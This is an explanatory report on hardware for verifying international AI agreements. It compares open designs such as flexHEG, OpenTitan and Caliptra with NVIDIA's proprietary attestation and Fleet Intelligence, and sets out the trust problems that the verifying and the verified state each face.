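# Open-source and proprietary designs for AI chip governance hardware that rival states could trust

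## What the hardware does and why rivals must trust it

AI chip governance hardware is circuitry, built into AI chips or attached beside them, that reports what the chips have done or limits what they can do. Researchers propose it mainly to check compliance with international agreements on AI. Training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips running for months, and chips, unlike data or algorithms, are physical objects that inspectors can count. An agreement could therefore set rules about computation and use the hardware to check whether the parties follow them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) calls the party whose chips are checked the prover and the party that checks them the verifier, and in an agreement between rivals each state would normally be both.

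Depending on the proposal, the hardware would count computation, confirm a chip's location, or stop a chip from running without a current licence. In every case the device sits in one state's data centre and produces evidence for another state. Both states must rely on it, but they have opposite reasons to doubt it. Advocates of open and proprietary designs disagree about how far publishing the device's design would remove those doubts.

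### From device key to checked report

The hardware has two main functions, attestation and metering. In attestation, a device signs a statement about its identity, its software or what it has computed, and an outsider can check that statement. Metering measures how much computation a chip has done, and of what kind. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes how a chip could combine the two.

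The chip keeps a private key that never leaves it, and a registry holds the matching public key before any measurement takes place. Anyone can use the public key to check what the chip signs with the private key. O'Gara and colleagues prefer that the chip generate its own key, since whoever makes a key in a factory could keep a copy.

A signature identifies the chip but not the software running on it. Measured boot records that software as the chip starts up. When the power comes on, code fixed permanently in the chip computes a fingerprint (a hash) of the next program, records it, and only then starts that program, which does the same for the one after it. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, an Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) document by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, gives the example of read-only code that measures a bootloader, which in turn measures the operating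 system's kernel. The bootloader must not be able to change the record about itself. Nothing measures the bottom layer, so somebody has to vouch for it. That layer belongs to the root of trust, the small part of a chip that holds its keys and checks the first code it runs. All later security depends on the root of trust.

An industry standard ties the device's identity to its software. Trusted Computing Group's *Hardware Requirements for a Device Identifier Composition Engine* (2024) specifies an identity value derived from a secret unique to the device and a fingerprint of the first code the device measures. Changing that code changes the identity, so altered firmware cannot be mistaken for the original. This works only if changeable software never has access to the device's secret, as Google's *Open Profile for DICE* states.

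The hardware also needs a secure counter. AI chips already contain performance counters for arithmetic operations, memory accesses and data traffic, but engineers use them for debugging and the chip's user can reset them. A secure counter must be out of the user's reach and keep its value when the power goes off. Its design must also account for sudden power loss, because a hostile owner could cut the power before the latest count reaches permanent storage. Researchers have not agreed on what to count. Clock cycles are fairly easy to protect, but they are only a proxy for the number of operations.

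Finally, the chip signs a report containing the count, the boot measurements and a fresh random number supplied by the outsider. The random number prevents the owner from reusing an old report. The outsider checks the signature against the registry, compares the measurements with reference values (the fingerprints of approved software) and adds up the counts from all the chips.

The sum still describes a set of chips rather than a particular model. To link it to a model, many proposals use a trusted execution environment, an area of a processor that isolates code and data from the machine's owner and can attest to what it runs. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes one that hashes a model's weights and code so a verifier can confirm that the model in use is the one that was trained and evaluated. It remains unclear whether existing AI chips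 can do this securely enough or whether states would need new ones.

Chipmakers already sell attestation, but metering that could withstand a hostile owner is much further off. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) lists metering among the mechanisms that still need research and development, and ranks adapting existing counters as the weakest of three possible designs against an adversary.

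### A claim of fewer than 10^26 operations

Suppose State A declares that a training run used fewer than 10^26 operations. A 2023 US executive order required developers to report runs above that number, until a later order revoked the requirement in January 2025. The EU's AI Act sets a threshold of 10^25. Ansari points out that both schemes depended on developers to report their own figures.

Take chips that each sustain 4 × 10^14 operations a second, a round number for illustration. A cluster of 30,000 would reach the limit after

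10^26 ÷ (30,000 × 4 × 10^14) ≈ 8.3 × 10^6 seconds,

or about 96 days. In the same time 33,000 chips would perform 1.1 × 10^26 operations, which breaks the limit. But if a tenth of those chips sent no report, the signed counts would add up to 9.9 × 10^25, and the run would appear to comply.

For the signed total to count as evidence, State B must believe that:

- each private key exists only inside its own chip, since with a copy State A could sign any number it liked on an ordinary computer;
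- the root of trust really governs the chip (Baker and colleagues warn of a decoy, a sound component that the rest of the chip does not depend on);
- the reference values are right, because if the chip's designer supplies them and sides with State A, a match proves very little;
- the meter catches every operation and nobody can wind it back;
- the finished chip follows its design and contains no hardware Trojan, a hidden malicious change made during design or manufacture;
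- nobody has tampered with the device since State B last had reason to trust it;
- nobody can install an update that makes the meter undercount;
- every chip in the run reported, and State A did not divide one large run into several smaller declarations;
- State A has no other chips on which it could have done the work.

An attestation cannot settle the last of these, because a report from one chip contains no information about chips outside the scheme. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites a count by the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the company that owned them. Some of the rest belong to smaller known firms, but hundreds of thousands to millions have no known owner. States would need inspections, satellite images and intelligence to account for these chips, whether the device's design is open or proprietary.

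State A has its own list. Before it lets the device into its data centre, it must believe that:

- the device sends out the agreed result and nothing else, although it may sit within reach of model weights, training data and code;
- the agreed result gives little away (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, would combine many devices' reports into a statement that a run stayed below a limit, without revealing the exact figure);
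- the device will not overcount and so accuse State A of a violation that never happened;
- neither State B nor the manufacturer can slow or stop the chips from a distance, including by setting off the mechanism that wipes keys or disables a chip when someone tampers with it;
- the device will not disable chips by accident, since even a low rate of false alarms matters in a cluster of thousands;
- no later update can add a function that State A would have refused at the start.

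The verifier fears false reports, while the prover fears spying, sabotage or remote shutdown. Governments already act on the prover's fears. In July 2025, for example, Chinese regulators summoned NVIDIA over alleged backdoors in its H20 chip. Ordinary attestation also discloses information about the customer. According to the privacy notice for its attestation service, NVIDIA collects users' IP addresses and the unique identity of each chip.

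Some remedies for one fear make the other worse. A monitor is harder to deceive when it can read more of a chip's internal state, but O'Gara and colleagues note that wider access also raises the risk of leaks and gives attackers more targets. Firmware updates pose a similar problem. Chip designers normally sign new firmware, and Baker and colleagues suggest that a verifier who distrusts the designer could have that authority transferred to itself. State B would then worry less about a meter that undercounts, but a rival would control firmware updates to State A's machines. O'Gara and colleagues mention a possible solution, in which chips reject any update that several international parties have not approved. This helps only if both states can confirm that the chips reject unapproved updates.

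Commercial attestation offers little guidance because it usually relies on the vendor being honest. NVIDIA, for instance, signs and hosts the reference values for its own products. Baker and colleagues consider a much harsher case, in which a government has coordinated the chip's designer and manufacturer, the cloud provider and the user against the verifier. Several of the security experts they interviewed said this differed from the threats they normally plan for.

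### What an open design would have to include

A reference implementation is a complete working design, published so that others can inspect, test, copy or adapt it. A chip passes through several layers between idea and use, and a project may call itself open after publishing only a few of them, which falls short of a complete design. One of these layers is RTL (register-transfer level), the source code from which a chip's circuits are generated.

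| Layer | What publication lets an outsider check | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | What the device should measure, sign and send, and whether the rules leave gaps | Whether any real device follows it |
| RTL | How the digital logic counts, who can reset the meter, what can reach the keys | Analog parts, and whether the chip came from this code |
| Firmware | What the device's programs do; with a repeatable build, the correct reference values | Whether a given chip runs this firmware and no other |
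| Physical layout | Whether the drawn circuits match the RTL, with nothing added | What the factory actually produced |
| Design tools | Whether the same source yields the same layout | Faults in any tool or component library that remains closed |
| Manufacturing | The planned steps, tests and custody arrangements | What happened to a particular batch |
| Device keys | How devices create keys, and which public keys are genuine | The private keys, which must stay secret, and any copies of them |
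| Update authority | Who may approve new firmware and how many signatures it needs | Whether a key holder has lost a key or acted under pressure |

In the last two rows, openness applies to procedures and public keys. Publishing a private key would make the attestation worthless, so even the most open design contains secrets. Someone has to show that only the device holds them.

Existing open projects don't cover the lower rows of the table. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra*, a root of trust for data-centre chips, has open RTL and firmware that chipmakers are supposed to adopt without modification. Its version 1.0 specification leaves out foundry components, analog circuits, physical countermeasures, testing after manufacture and the security of the manufacturing process. It also excludes attacks that involve opening the chip's package, which a state holding the chip could attempt. Caliptra has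 no compute meter either, because its designers limited it to identity and measurement. OpenTitan, another open root of trust, has similar limits. Building a chip from it still requires analog parts, foundry components and vendor software, which belong to chip vendors and foundries, according to lowRISC, the company that runs the project.

Publishing an interface is a far smaller step than publishing a design. The interface tells outsiders how to request a report and how to read it. An IETF wiki page, for example, shows how anyone can fetch reference values for NVIDIA products from a public web service. A chipmaker can go further and publish the code for a software agent, a program on the host computer that collects the chip's readings and passes them on. An outsider who studied all of that code would still not know how the chip produced the readings. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified*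 (2025) examines the trusted execution environment on NVIDIA's chips through experiments with the kernel module, the system's only open-source component, but offers only reasoned speculation about some parts that the module doesn't reach.

O'Gara and colleagues propose publishing only the governance mechanism and keeping the rest of the AI chip confidential. This is easier for a separate device next to the chip than for a meter inside it, because a meter's accuracy depends on its connections to the arithmetic units, which are part of the design the chipmaker wants to protect.

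### Why the choice comes before any agreement

No agreement of this kind exists yet, but Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight sets of proposals. The design question matters now because the hardware would take years to develop and deploy. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip mechanisms, and that the new chips would take another four years to spread widely. O'Gara and colleagues argue that research cannot wait for policymakers to ask for it, because the stock of chips without such mechanisms keeps growing. Domestic law might also settle the design before an international agreement does. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in 2025, would require location verification on exported AI chips. Negotiators could then inherit a device that one side's companies built to serve that side's purposes.

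There are four competing positions on how to design the hardware. The first is to publish a complete design that any state can audit, as Petrie and colleagues propose for flexHEG, their scheme for a small monitoring processor beside each AI chip. The second is to leave the design to chipmakers, who already sell attestation and have trade secrets to protect. The third is to let only governments examine the design, in confidence. The fourth is for each state to check its rival with equipment that it alone needs to trust, instead of a shared device.

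## The case for publishing the whole design

The argument for publishing the whole design starts from the lack of a third party that rival states both trust. Such a party could inspect their data centres and report only whether each state had complied, but Petrie and colleagues consider one extremely difficult to find or create, so they propose a device instead. A flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (flexHEG) would check agreed rules on the spot and release only the result. No state could rely on the device without some way to find out what it does, so they conclude that the design must be fully open source and auditable. *FlexHEG Interim Report 2024* (2024) had already set the same condition.

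The idea came from the researcher David "davidad" Dalrymple. ARIA, a British government agency that funds ambitious research, commissioned a three-part series on it, beginning with the overview by Petrie and colleagues. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) covers the engineering, and *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) covers agreements between states.

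The argument shows only that every party relying on the device must be able to inspect it, which two governments could arrange by exchanging files in confidence. Publication becomes more useful as the number of parties grows, and Petrie and colleagues imagine a quorum of states setting rules for chips that private companies may own. In *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, published by the US think tank IFP, Ammann and Dalrymple argue that open work also lets many more specialists test a device, improve it and come to trust it, which helps even when there are only two parties.

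### How flexHEG would work

The guarantee processor is a small general-purpose computer that reads the data and instructions going to and from the AI chip. It checks them against the agreed rules and signs a certificate if the chip complied. Because the checking happens on the device, model weights and training data can stay where they are. The owner decides whether to show anyone the certificate.

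A guarantee processor that only takes readings from outside the AI chip's data path is fairly easy to fool. A plug-in card can copy the chip's memory, but an attacker could alter the copy as it passes through several other components. Petrie and Aarne therefore prefer an "interlock", which puts the guarantee processor on the data path. If everything entering or leaving the AI chip has to pass through the interlock, the interlock's designers can treat the chip as a black box, so they need to know much less about its internals and trust them much less.

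The interlock would also encrypt all data leaving the enclosure so that only approved chips could read it. To do this, each guarantee processor needs a list of the others' public keys. Petrie and Aarne suggest that every party monitoring the factory publish its own list, so outsiders could compare them.

Their method for counting the operations in a training run shows how the parts fit together:

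1. The operator switches every chip off for long enough to clear its memory. Each interlock then generates a new identifier for itself and sets its count to zero.
2. As a chip works, its interlock adds the operations to its own entry in a log.
3. When the chip sends data, the interlock attaches the whole log, which has an entry for every chip whose work could have contributed.
4. The receiving interlock copies any entries it lacks. Where both logs have an entry for the same chip, it keeps the higher number.

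Separate entries for each chip prevent double counting. Suppose one chip does 2,000 operations and passes the result to a second chip, which does 1,000 more and sends it back. With a single running total, the first chip would add the incoming 3,000 to its own 2,000 and record 5,000. With separate entries, it records 2,000 and 1,000, for the correct total of 3,000. A log covering a million chips would take about 30 megabytes.

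This would close a gap in State A's false declaration, where a tenth of the chips sent no report, because the log attached to the finished model would include every chip that contributed. State A could still save a half-trained model and load it into a "new" run as outside data. To prevent this, the interlocks would fingerprint all incoming data and accept large amounts only after an auditor vouched for them or a long delay passed. Petrie and Aarne calculate that if the interlocks stopped each run at 10^26 operations and imposed a three-month wait, reaching 10^27 would take at least 30 months.

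However, the method assumes that each interlock has a count of the operations its own chip has performed. Petrie and Aarne suggest taking this count from the chip's performance counters, the instructions sent to it or its power use. The counters are part of the closed chip, so a state that distrusts the chip gains little from an open processor that copies their readings. Petrie and Aarne also propose a more ambitious approach, in which the developer declares every operation and the guarantee processor recomputes a random sample to check the results. Ideally, the processor would be fast enough to keep up with one of the 192 computing units on NVIDIA's Blackwell chip. They say this approach still needs significant research, and that hidden state inside the AI chip could make the checks difficult. Until these problems are solved, the AI chip's design can stay secret, but states will still have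 to trust the chip to some extent.

For outside developers, Petrie and Aarne favour putting the interlock in the network interface controller, the component that connects chips to the wider data-centre network, because operators can already replace it with another manufacturer's version. But in the NVIDIA racks they describe, 72 chips exchange data over separate, faster links. An interlock in the network controller would guard the connection between the rack and the rest of the data centre, but not the traffic inside the rack.

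Closer to the chip there is more data to handle. Petrie and Aarne allow about 75 operations to encrypt and authenticate each byte. On NVIDIA's H100, which can perform 1.98 × 10^15 simple operations a second, encrypting the links between neighbouring chips would need the equivalent of

(900 × 10^9 × 75) ÷ (1.98 × 10^15) ≈ 3%

of the chip's computing power. The figure is about 0.5% for the slower connection to the wider network and 11% for all traffic between the chip and its memory.

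The secure enclosure protects all of this from physical interference. A tamper-evident casing is enough if the device only has to report on past work and inspectors can visit. Ansari also argues for tamper evidence rather than absolute tamperproofing, by analogy with international nuclear inspection. If the device has to enforce rules on future work, the casing must also disable the chip before an attacker can free it. For example, the casing might contain a conductive mesh. Cutting the mesh would change its electrical properties, which would trigger a voltage surge or blow thousands of tiny fuses across the chip.

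Data centres make it hard to seal chips inside tamper-resistant enclosures. A current chip gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat, so the enclosure has to let air or coolant through. Hardware also breaks, and it is hard to repair if nobody may open the enclosure. Meta's 54-day training run for its Llama 3 model had 466 interruptions, and the company traced most of the unexpected ones to hardware. Petrie and Aarne concede that a state could probably defeat the best enclosures available now. They don't know how much this would cost per device, which is the figure that matters if the state has to tamper with thousands of them.

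### What the chipmaker could keep secret

The guarantee processor needs none of the technology that makes an AI chip valuable. It starts up securely, encrypts data, checks signatures and applies rules, and many ordinary security chips already do most of this. According to Petrie and Aarne, it can be smaller, simpler and slower than the AI chip, so its developers could publish its design without revealing trade secrets. The processor could even be attached to a rival's chips.

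This advantage shrinks as the processor is integrated more closely with the AI chip. Putting both on the same piece of silicon would make the processor's signals much harder to falsify, but such deep integration would make outside audits difficult. As a compromise, Petrie and Aarne suggest a self-contained block with a public design inside an otherwise closed chip. Reprogramming a processor already in the chip would be quicker. NVIDIA's chips reportedly contain 10 to 40 small processors based on RISC-V, an open standard for processor instructions, and some of these have full access to the chip. But the open standard does not make the circuits public, so auditors would be checking firmware on hardware they could not examine.

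Publishing the enclosure would be harder. Petrie and Aarne found four devices on sale with the highest rating under FIPS 140, a US government standard for security hardware. IBM and a company called Private Machines sell them, and neither has published much about the devices' tamper defences. Petrie and Aarne attribute this to the hardware industry's habit of relying on secrecy. A fully open flexHEG would have to disclose the kind of information these companies withhold.

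Openness would also rule out some checks. Software could be used to estimate from a chip's power use and traffic whether it was doing forbidden work, but a state that knew the test could adjust its work to pass. Petrie and Aarne think it would be hard to keep such a test secret from another state, and impossible under an agreement that depends on openness. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report from the University of Oxford, recommend open infrastructure but advise states to keep part of their own model evaluations secret. Secret tests bring back the prover's fear of spying, because they might do more than they should. Harack and colleagues suggest developing methods to show that a private test does what its owner declares, though they accept these may never be perfect.

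### Backdoors and updates

Petrie and Aarne list 25 requirements for a full flexHEG, three of which deal with backdoors. The device must contain no hidden means of surveillance or control. It must have no deliberate flaw that would let insiders escape the rules. Third parties must be able to verify that it works as expected.

In *flexHEG*, a recorded talk, Davidad specifies more exactly who should be able to rely on what. The owner must be certain that the device will never help anyone covertly read or alter data, whatever firmware it later receives. The governing authority must be certain that it can block forbidden computations, even if a foreign government is secretly helping the owner. It may block them only under disclosed policies, and it may not have a secret off-switch.

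He also wants every core function to work without an outgoing connection. Instructions could arrive through a data diode, a link whose hardware carries data in only one direction. A device could even work out its location from signed satellite signals received this way. A diode reassures the prover more directly than published code can, because it blocks anything the firmware might send. Certificates would still have to reach the verifier, but the owner could examine them and hand them over separately.

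Petrie and colleagues address another of the prover's fears by separating the tamper response from the guarantee processor, so that nobody can trigger it remotely. To exclude backdoors, Petrie and Aarne suggest measures beyond publishing the design. One is to compare randomly chosen chips with the published design. Another is to use chips whose circuits users can configure after manufacture, because a factory would find it harder to plant a useful Trojan in them. They also consider running the same instructions on processors from several manufacturers and taking a majority vote.

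A firmware update could undo all of these precautions, so a flexHEG would accept one only if at least *k* of *n* named parties had signed it. In Petrie and Aarne's published procedure, the device computes a fingerprint of the new firmware, ignores signatures from anyone not on its list, counts each signer once and installs the update only if at least *k* signatures are valid. Publishing the code would let every party check that it makes no exception for the manufacturer.

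A higher *k* makes it harder for an attacker to force an update through, since that takes *k* signing keys, but easier for signers to block one, since that takes only *n* − *k* + 1 refusals. With five states and four required signatures, any two can block a change. With two rivals and both signatures required, neither can impose a new rule on the other, but either can also block an urgent security fix. Petrie and Aarne would set different thresholds for different changes, so that adjusting a number within an agreed range needed fewer signatures than replacing the whole system. An update could also change the list of signers or the threshold, so a scheme that began with a few allies could admit other states later.

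If the hardware only reports, updates can be voluntary, because each report identifies the version that produced it. A device that enforces rules needs some way to make owners install updates. One option is a licence that expires unless the owner keeps the firmware up to date. Petrie and colleagues give three months as an example interval, while Davidad would allow new policies perhaps every ten minutes, to deal with emergencies. But if chips stop when a licence expires, the states that issue licences can shut down a rival's data centre by not renewing them. Petrie and Aarne propose a minimum set of permissions that nobody can revoke, perhaps with the chips running at reduced speed. However, if someone finds a security flaw in that fallback, nobody can fix it without the users' cooperation.

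### Adapting an existing design or making a new one

States would not have to design the hardware from scratch. Aarne and Petrie expect an international body to quickly adopt an interim standard based on existing technology, then work on a permanent one. They doubt that commercial security designs would be good enough, because chipmakers build them to withstand weaker adversaries, are under pressure to release products quickly, and often tie the designs closely to other proprietary parts. Non-profit open projects avoid many of these problems, and Aarne and Petrie name three that could contribute directly.

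| Project | What it is | What it could supply | What flexHEG would still need |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenTitan | A security chip design with a small processor and circuits for encryption, keys, random numbers and secure start-up | A base for the guarantee processor | Much more speed, access to the AI chip's data, a meter |
| Caliptra | A root of trust that chipmakers build into larger data-centre chips | Device identity, measured boot and attestation | A processor to run the agreed rules, a meter, physical defences |
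| seL4 | An operating-system kernel with a computer-checked proof that its code matches its specification | Strict separation between programs on the guarantee processor | All of the hardware, which the proof assumes works correctly |

OpenTitan comes closest to a guarantee processor. Some of the features Petrie and Aarne consider necessary are normal for a security chip, including secure start-up, protection against a return to older firmware, random number generation and public-key cryptography. Others are far beyond what OpenTitan can do, such as encrypting 800 gigabits a second, reading the AI chip's memory and storing months of logs. Petrie and Aarne estimate that designing a suitable processor block would take 10 to 40 person-years, possibly starting from a project like OpenTitan. The existing pieces also can't be combined as they are, because seL4 needs a memory management unit and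 OpenTitan's main processor doesn't have one.

Davidad bases his case for seL4 on HACMS, a programme that the US defence research agency DARPA ran in the 2010s. He thinks it showed that developers can make software with no exploitable bugs. He would like NVIDIA's drivers to run on seL4 with proofs of their own, a large job that AI could partly automate. He is less sure that anyone can secure hardware against physical and electromagnetic attack. A proof can therefore reduce the need to trust the device's programmers, but both states would still have to worry about whether the chip and its casing are secure.

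Publication also doesn't guarantee that reviewers will find a deliberate weakness. Aarne and Petrie point to two published US encryption standards, DES and Dual_EC_DRBG, that people have suspected the National Security Agency of subtly weakening. Reviewers could read both standards in full, but they couldn't tell from the text why the designers had made particular choices. Aarne and Petrie therefore propose an international review of existing designs in which somebody has to justify each choice. A sufficiently suspicious state might still insist on a new design.

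In a joint project, engineers from rival states would justify each decision as they made it. Hiding a weakness usually requires a choice that looks odd beside the alternatives, and whoever proposed it would have to defend it to rivals with every reason to object. But joint design also lets a state that plans to cheat influence the result. Petrie and Aarne warn that a state could steer the enclosure towards a design that its own laser attacks can defeat, and that such weaknesses may be very hard to rule out. Requiring engineers to justify their choices works best where reviewers understand the subject well enough to recognise a bad reason, and the science of physical defences is less developed than cryptography.

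Aarne and Petrie suggest dividing the work by component. States could adapt existing logic and firmware, which reviewers can check fairly well after the fact, and develop the enclosure together from scratch. This seems sensible, but joint development is the slowest form of cooperation, and states would need it for the component that is hardest to check. If they could not develop the enclosure together, rival blocs could each supply their own overlapping parts.

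### Developing it in public

Harack and colleagues also want open development, though they are sceptical about new mechanisms inside AI chips. They argue that outsiders cannot easily scrutinise closely guarded design and production processes, or verify the whole structure of a finished advanced chip. They prefer simple devices elsewhere in the data centre, such as in the network equipment. States could make these together in older factories, perhaps after only months of focused work. This is a reason to put a flexHEG in the network controller rather than on the AI chip.

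Harack and colleagues recommend that one or more open projects develop verification equipment and procedures for others to use, with repeated contests such as bug bounties, which pay people for finding faults. Such contests are especially attractive for a device that rival states will share, because a state can send its own specialists to attack the design long before it has to decide on an agreement.

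Ammann and Dalrymple want a government to back the work because, they argue, no company has the right combination of skills, resources and incentives, and markets tend to undersupply security. They propose a three-year public programme costing about $30 million, run either by several competing teams, in the style of DARPA, or by a single dedicated research organisation. The programme would aim to build a prototype that works in realistic conditions, which industry would then develop into a product. As evidence for doing this openly, they cite cybersecurity, where outside scrutiny has long helped to expose flaws.

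Ammann and Dalrymple's plan becomes less open at the end. Industry would implement the technology independently "to open specifications", but chipmakers could meet those specifications with secret circuits and firmware. Ammann and Dalrymple also want independent experts to be able to check the hardware for backdoors, so any public funding would need to come with the condition that experts can check the finished product.

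### What developers have built so far

Most of the working examples combine open software with closed hardware. *Exploration of secure hardware solutions for safe AI deployment* (2023) describes a joint project between the Future of Life Institute (a non-profit concerned with AI risks) and the startup Mithril Security. The project addresses the case where a company leases its model to a customer it does not trust. The model runs on the customer's machine inside an SGX enclave, Intel's version of a trusted execution environment. The enclave hides the weights from the customer and lets the company track usage and switch the model off.

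Mithril Security's *Technical collaboration with the Future of Life Institute* describes a proof of concept showing that metering and remote control can work together on existing machines. Anyone may copy and adapt its code, which builds on BlindAI, an open framework that the security firm Quarkslab had audited. The project used ordinary Intel processors, which limited its performance, and the developers had not yet dealt with some known hardware attacks. Its guarantees also depend on Intel's closed chip, and a state that distrusts Intel would learn nothing about that chip from the published code.

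The same partners followed it with AICert, a tool that records how a developer adapted a model. *Verifiable Training of AI Models* (Aguirre and Millet, 2024) explains that AICert relies on Trusted Platform Modules, security components found in most servers. These record fingerprints of the machine's software and tie the training code and data to the resulting weights. The code is public, but the tool covers only fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) and runs only on Microsoft's Azure cloud. When Aguirre and Millet wrote, no third party had audited AICert and nobody had tested how well it resisted attack. It also used virtual security modules, so a verifier would have to trust the cloud provider.

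Work on flexHEG hardware is at an earlier stage. Petrie and Aarne mention a prototype that measures an AI chip's power use in fine detail from outside. Power readings are hard to fake without physically altering the machine, and they can help identify the type of work or expose inconsistencies in other measurements. Such a device is not an interlock because it does not control the chip's data. A team listed by PL Network, a technology directory, says it is designing open, tamper-proof computing hardware that can enforce policies locally. The team reports having demonstrated prototypes at the AI Security Forum and elsewhere, and having raised initial funding from philanthropists.

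More pieces of a flexHEG may follow. *New funding round on hardware-enabled mechanisms (HEMs)* invites prototypes that locate a chip to within roughly 100 to 500 kilometres by timing its replies to nearby servers. It favours either open-source implementations or organisations able to provide the service themselves. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) cites new work by Happel on tamper-proof enclosures for AI chips. None of these projects is a complete flexHEG. In April 2026 Ansari still listed flexHEG among the mechanisms that need research and development, although Petrie and Aarne had hoped it would be ready for large-scale use by 2027.

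## The case for leaving the design to chipmakers

Proprietary mechanisms have the advantage of already existing. NVIDIA has sold chips that can attest to their identity and firmware since its Hopper generation, which includes the H100, whereas no complete flexHEG exists. A government that wanted signed evidence from AI chips this year would have to start with what chipmakers ship.

Chipmakers also control the AI chip itself, which is the best place for a governance mechanism because signals are hardest to falsify there. Petrie and Aarne add that smugglers would struggle to divert chips before the monitor was attached, since the factory would make the chip and monitor from the same mask, the template for a chip's circuits.

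Deep integration takes knowledge and access that outsiders lack. Graviton, an early academic design for a trusted execution environment on a graphics processing unit (GPU, the kind of AI chip NVIDIA sells), required changes to the part of the chip that receives commands. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026) recounts that Graviton's inventors could only evaluate it in emulation, because NVIDIA's GPUs are proprietary. NVIDIA could change the GPU itself, and its engineers began with an existing feature that stops people copying decoded films out of the GPU's memory. They got the extra circuits they needed into the H100 late in its development. Outsiders designing a meter would face the same difficulty as Graviton's inventors, because they don't know which internal signals track the chip's arithmetic or what can reset them.

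The vendor can also change chips after selling them. NVIDIA's GPUs run only firmware that NVIDIA has signed, so nobody else can add a function or repair a flaw. New circuits would take years to spread, but a firmware update could reach chips already in use. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, puts the cost of a firmware update for rapid location checks at under $1 million, while designing a leading AI chip costs more than $500 million. When Gu and colleagues found weaknesses in how NVIDIA protects data travelling between a computer's main processor and its GPU, they reported them to the company's security team, since only NVIDIA can change the closed parts.

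### From the key in the chip to the customer

Gu and colleagues, who work at IBM and Ohio State University, studied the H100 by intercepting messages between its components and comparing them with NVIDIA's patents, talks and forum posts. According to their reconstruction, an attestation works like this:

1. During manufacture, the factory burns a secret device identity key into fuses inside the GPU. NVIDIA signs a certificate for the matching public key.
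2. When the GPU starts up, several small security processors load their firmware in turn, each step checking NVIDIA's signature on the next. On some boards the chain starts outside the GPU, in a security controller made by Microchip.
3. The GPU combines its fused secret with fingerprints of its firmware to produce a second key, the attestation key. It then signs a certificate for that key with the identity key.
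4. The customer's checking software requests a report, which the GPU signs with the attestation key. The report has 64 records for fingerprints of firmware and settings, as well as the version numbers.
5. The checking software follows a chain of five certificates up to NVIDIA's root certificate. It uses its own copy of the root, because a compromised driver could supply a false one, and asks an NVIDIA server whether any certificate has been revoked.
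6. It downloads the reference values for those versions from another NVIDIA server and compares them with the report.
7. If everything matches, the customer can let the GPU start work.

Customers can run the comparison themselves or send the evidence to NVIDIA's Remote Attestation Service, which returns a signed result, as NVIDIA's *Architecture Overview* explains. Intel (2026) also offers a service that attests NVIDIA GPUs together with the protected virtual machine that uses them. But another company can only run the comparison, because the reference values still come from NVIDIA.

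The result doesn't show how much the GPU has computed. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists everything in it, including the GPU's model and unique identity, its firmware versions, whether the measurements matched, and whether debugging was on. In the earlier example of a declared training run, State B would learn that State A's GPUs were genuine and ran approved firmware, but it would have no figure to compare with the limit of 10^26 operations. The GPU's performance counters can't currently provide that figure. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, explain that NVIDIA disables them in full confidential mode because an attacker could use them to infer what the GPU is doing. NVIDIA would therefore have to design a meter that could count operations in this mode without exposing the customer's work.

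The attestation also covers less of the software than a customer might expect. In a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a user reports that the check still passed with a modified NVIDIA driver. According to the reply, the GPU measures the firmware the driver loads onto it, and NVIDIA's attestation does not check the driver directly. Something else has to verify the driver, normally the main processor's attestation. Since NVIDIA's confidential mode works only with certain Intel and AMD processors, a foreign state would have to trust a second American company as well.

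Some details remain unclear even to specialists. NVIDIA's patents and a talk by its engineers differ on which security processor produces the attestation report. Gu and colleagues conclude that this makes no difference to security, because both processors are inside the trusted part of the chip. That is reasonable for a customer who trusts NVIDIA, but an inspector from a rival state would need to know which processor can reach the signing key in order to look for unauthorised ways to use it.

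### What Fleet Intelligence opens to inspection

In December 2025 NVIDIA announced a monitoring service, later named Fleet Intelligence, and denied in the same post that its GPUs contain tracking hardware, kill switches or backdoors. The service was generally available by May 2026, when Converge Digest reported on it. Data-centre operators can choose to install a software agent on each machine. The agent sends readings such as temperature, power use, utilisation and errors to a cloud service that NVIDIA runs. It is read-only, so it cannot change the GPU's settings.

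The service also checks integrity on newer GPUs, daily or on demand. NVIDIA says the agent collects signed measurements from the GPU and sends them to the Remote Attestation Service, which returns a pass or a fail. The Standard's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling* cites an NVIDIA official who said the software's communication with the company's servers could also give a sense of where a chip is.

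NVIDIA has published the agent's source code so that customers can audit it, which gives them useful assurance. They can see what the agent collects, write the readings to a local file, or run it offline. A March 2026 version is under the Apache 2.0 licence, according to its README (NVIDIA, 2026), so anyone can modify and reuse the code. The agent can also send readings to any server that accepts a common open format, so an inspectorate could collect them without going through NVIDIA.

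However, the agent is only the top layer. NVIDIA's *Architecture* shows that GPU readings pass from the GPU through the driver and then through Data Center GPU Manager (DCGM), a management program, before reaching the agent.

| Layer | What NVIDIA publishes | What stays closed |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | Full source code | The cloud service that receives the readings |
| DCGM | Basic libraries | Some functions, including diagnostics and tests |
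| Attestation | Software tools, certificates and reference values | The inner workings of NVIDIA's verification service |
| Driver | Source code of the open kernel modules | Other parts, including the CUDA component that programs use to reach the GPU |
| GPU firmware | Signed binaries and their fingerprints | Source code |
| GPU hardware | Overviews and patents | Circuit designs and most register specifications |
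| Keys | Public keys, in certificates | Private keys, and any proof that nobody kept a copy |

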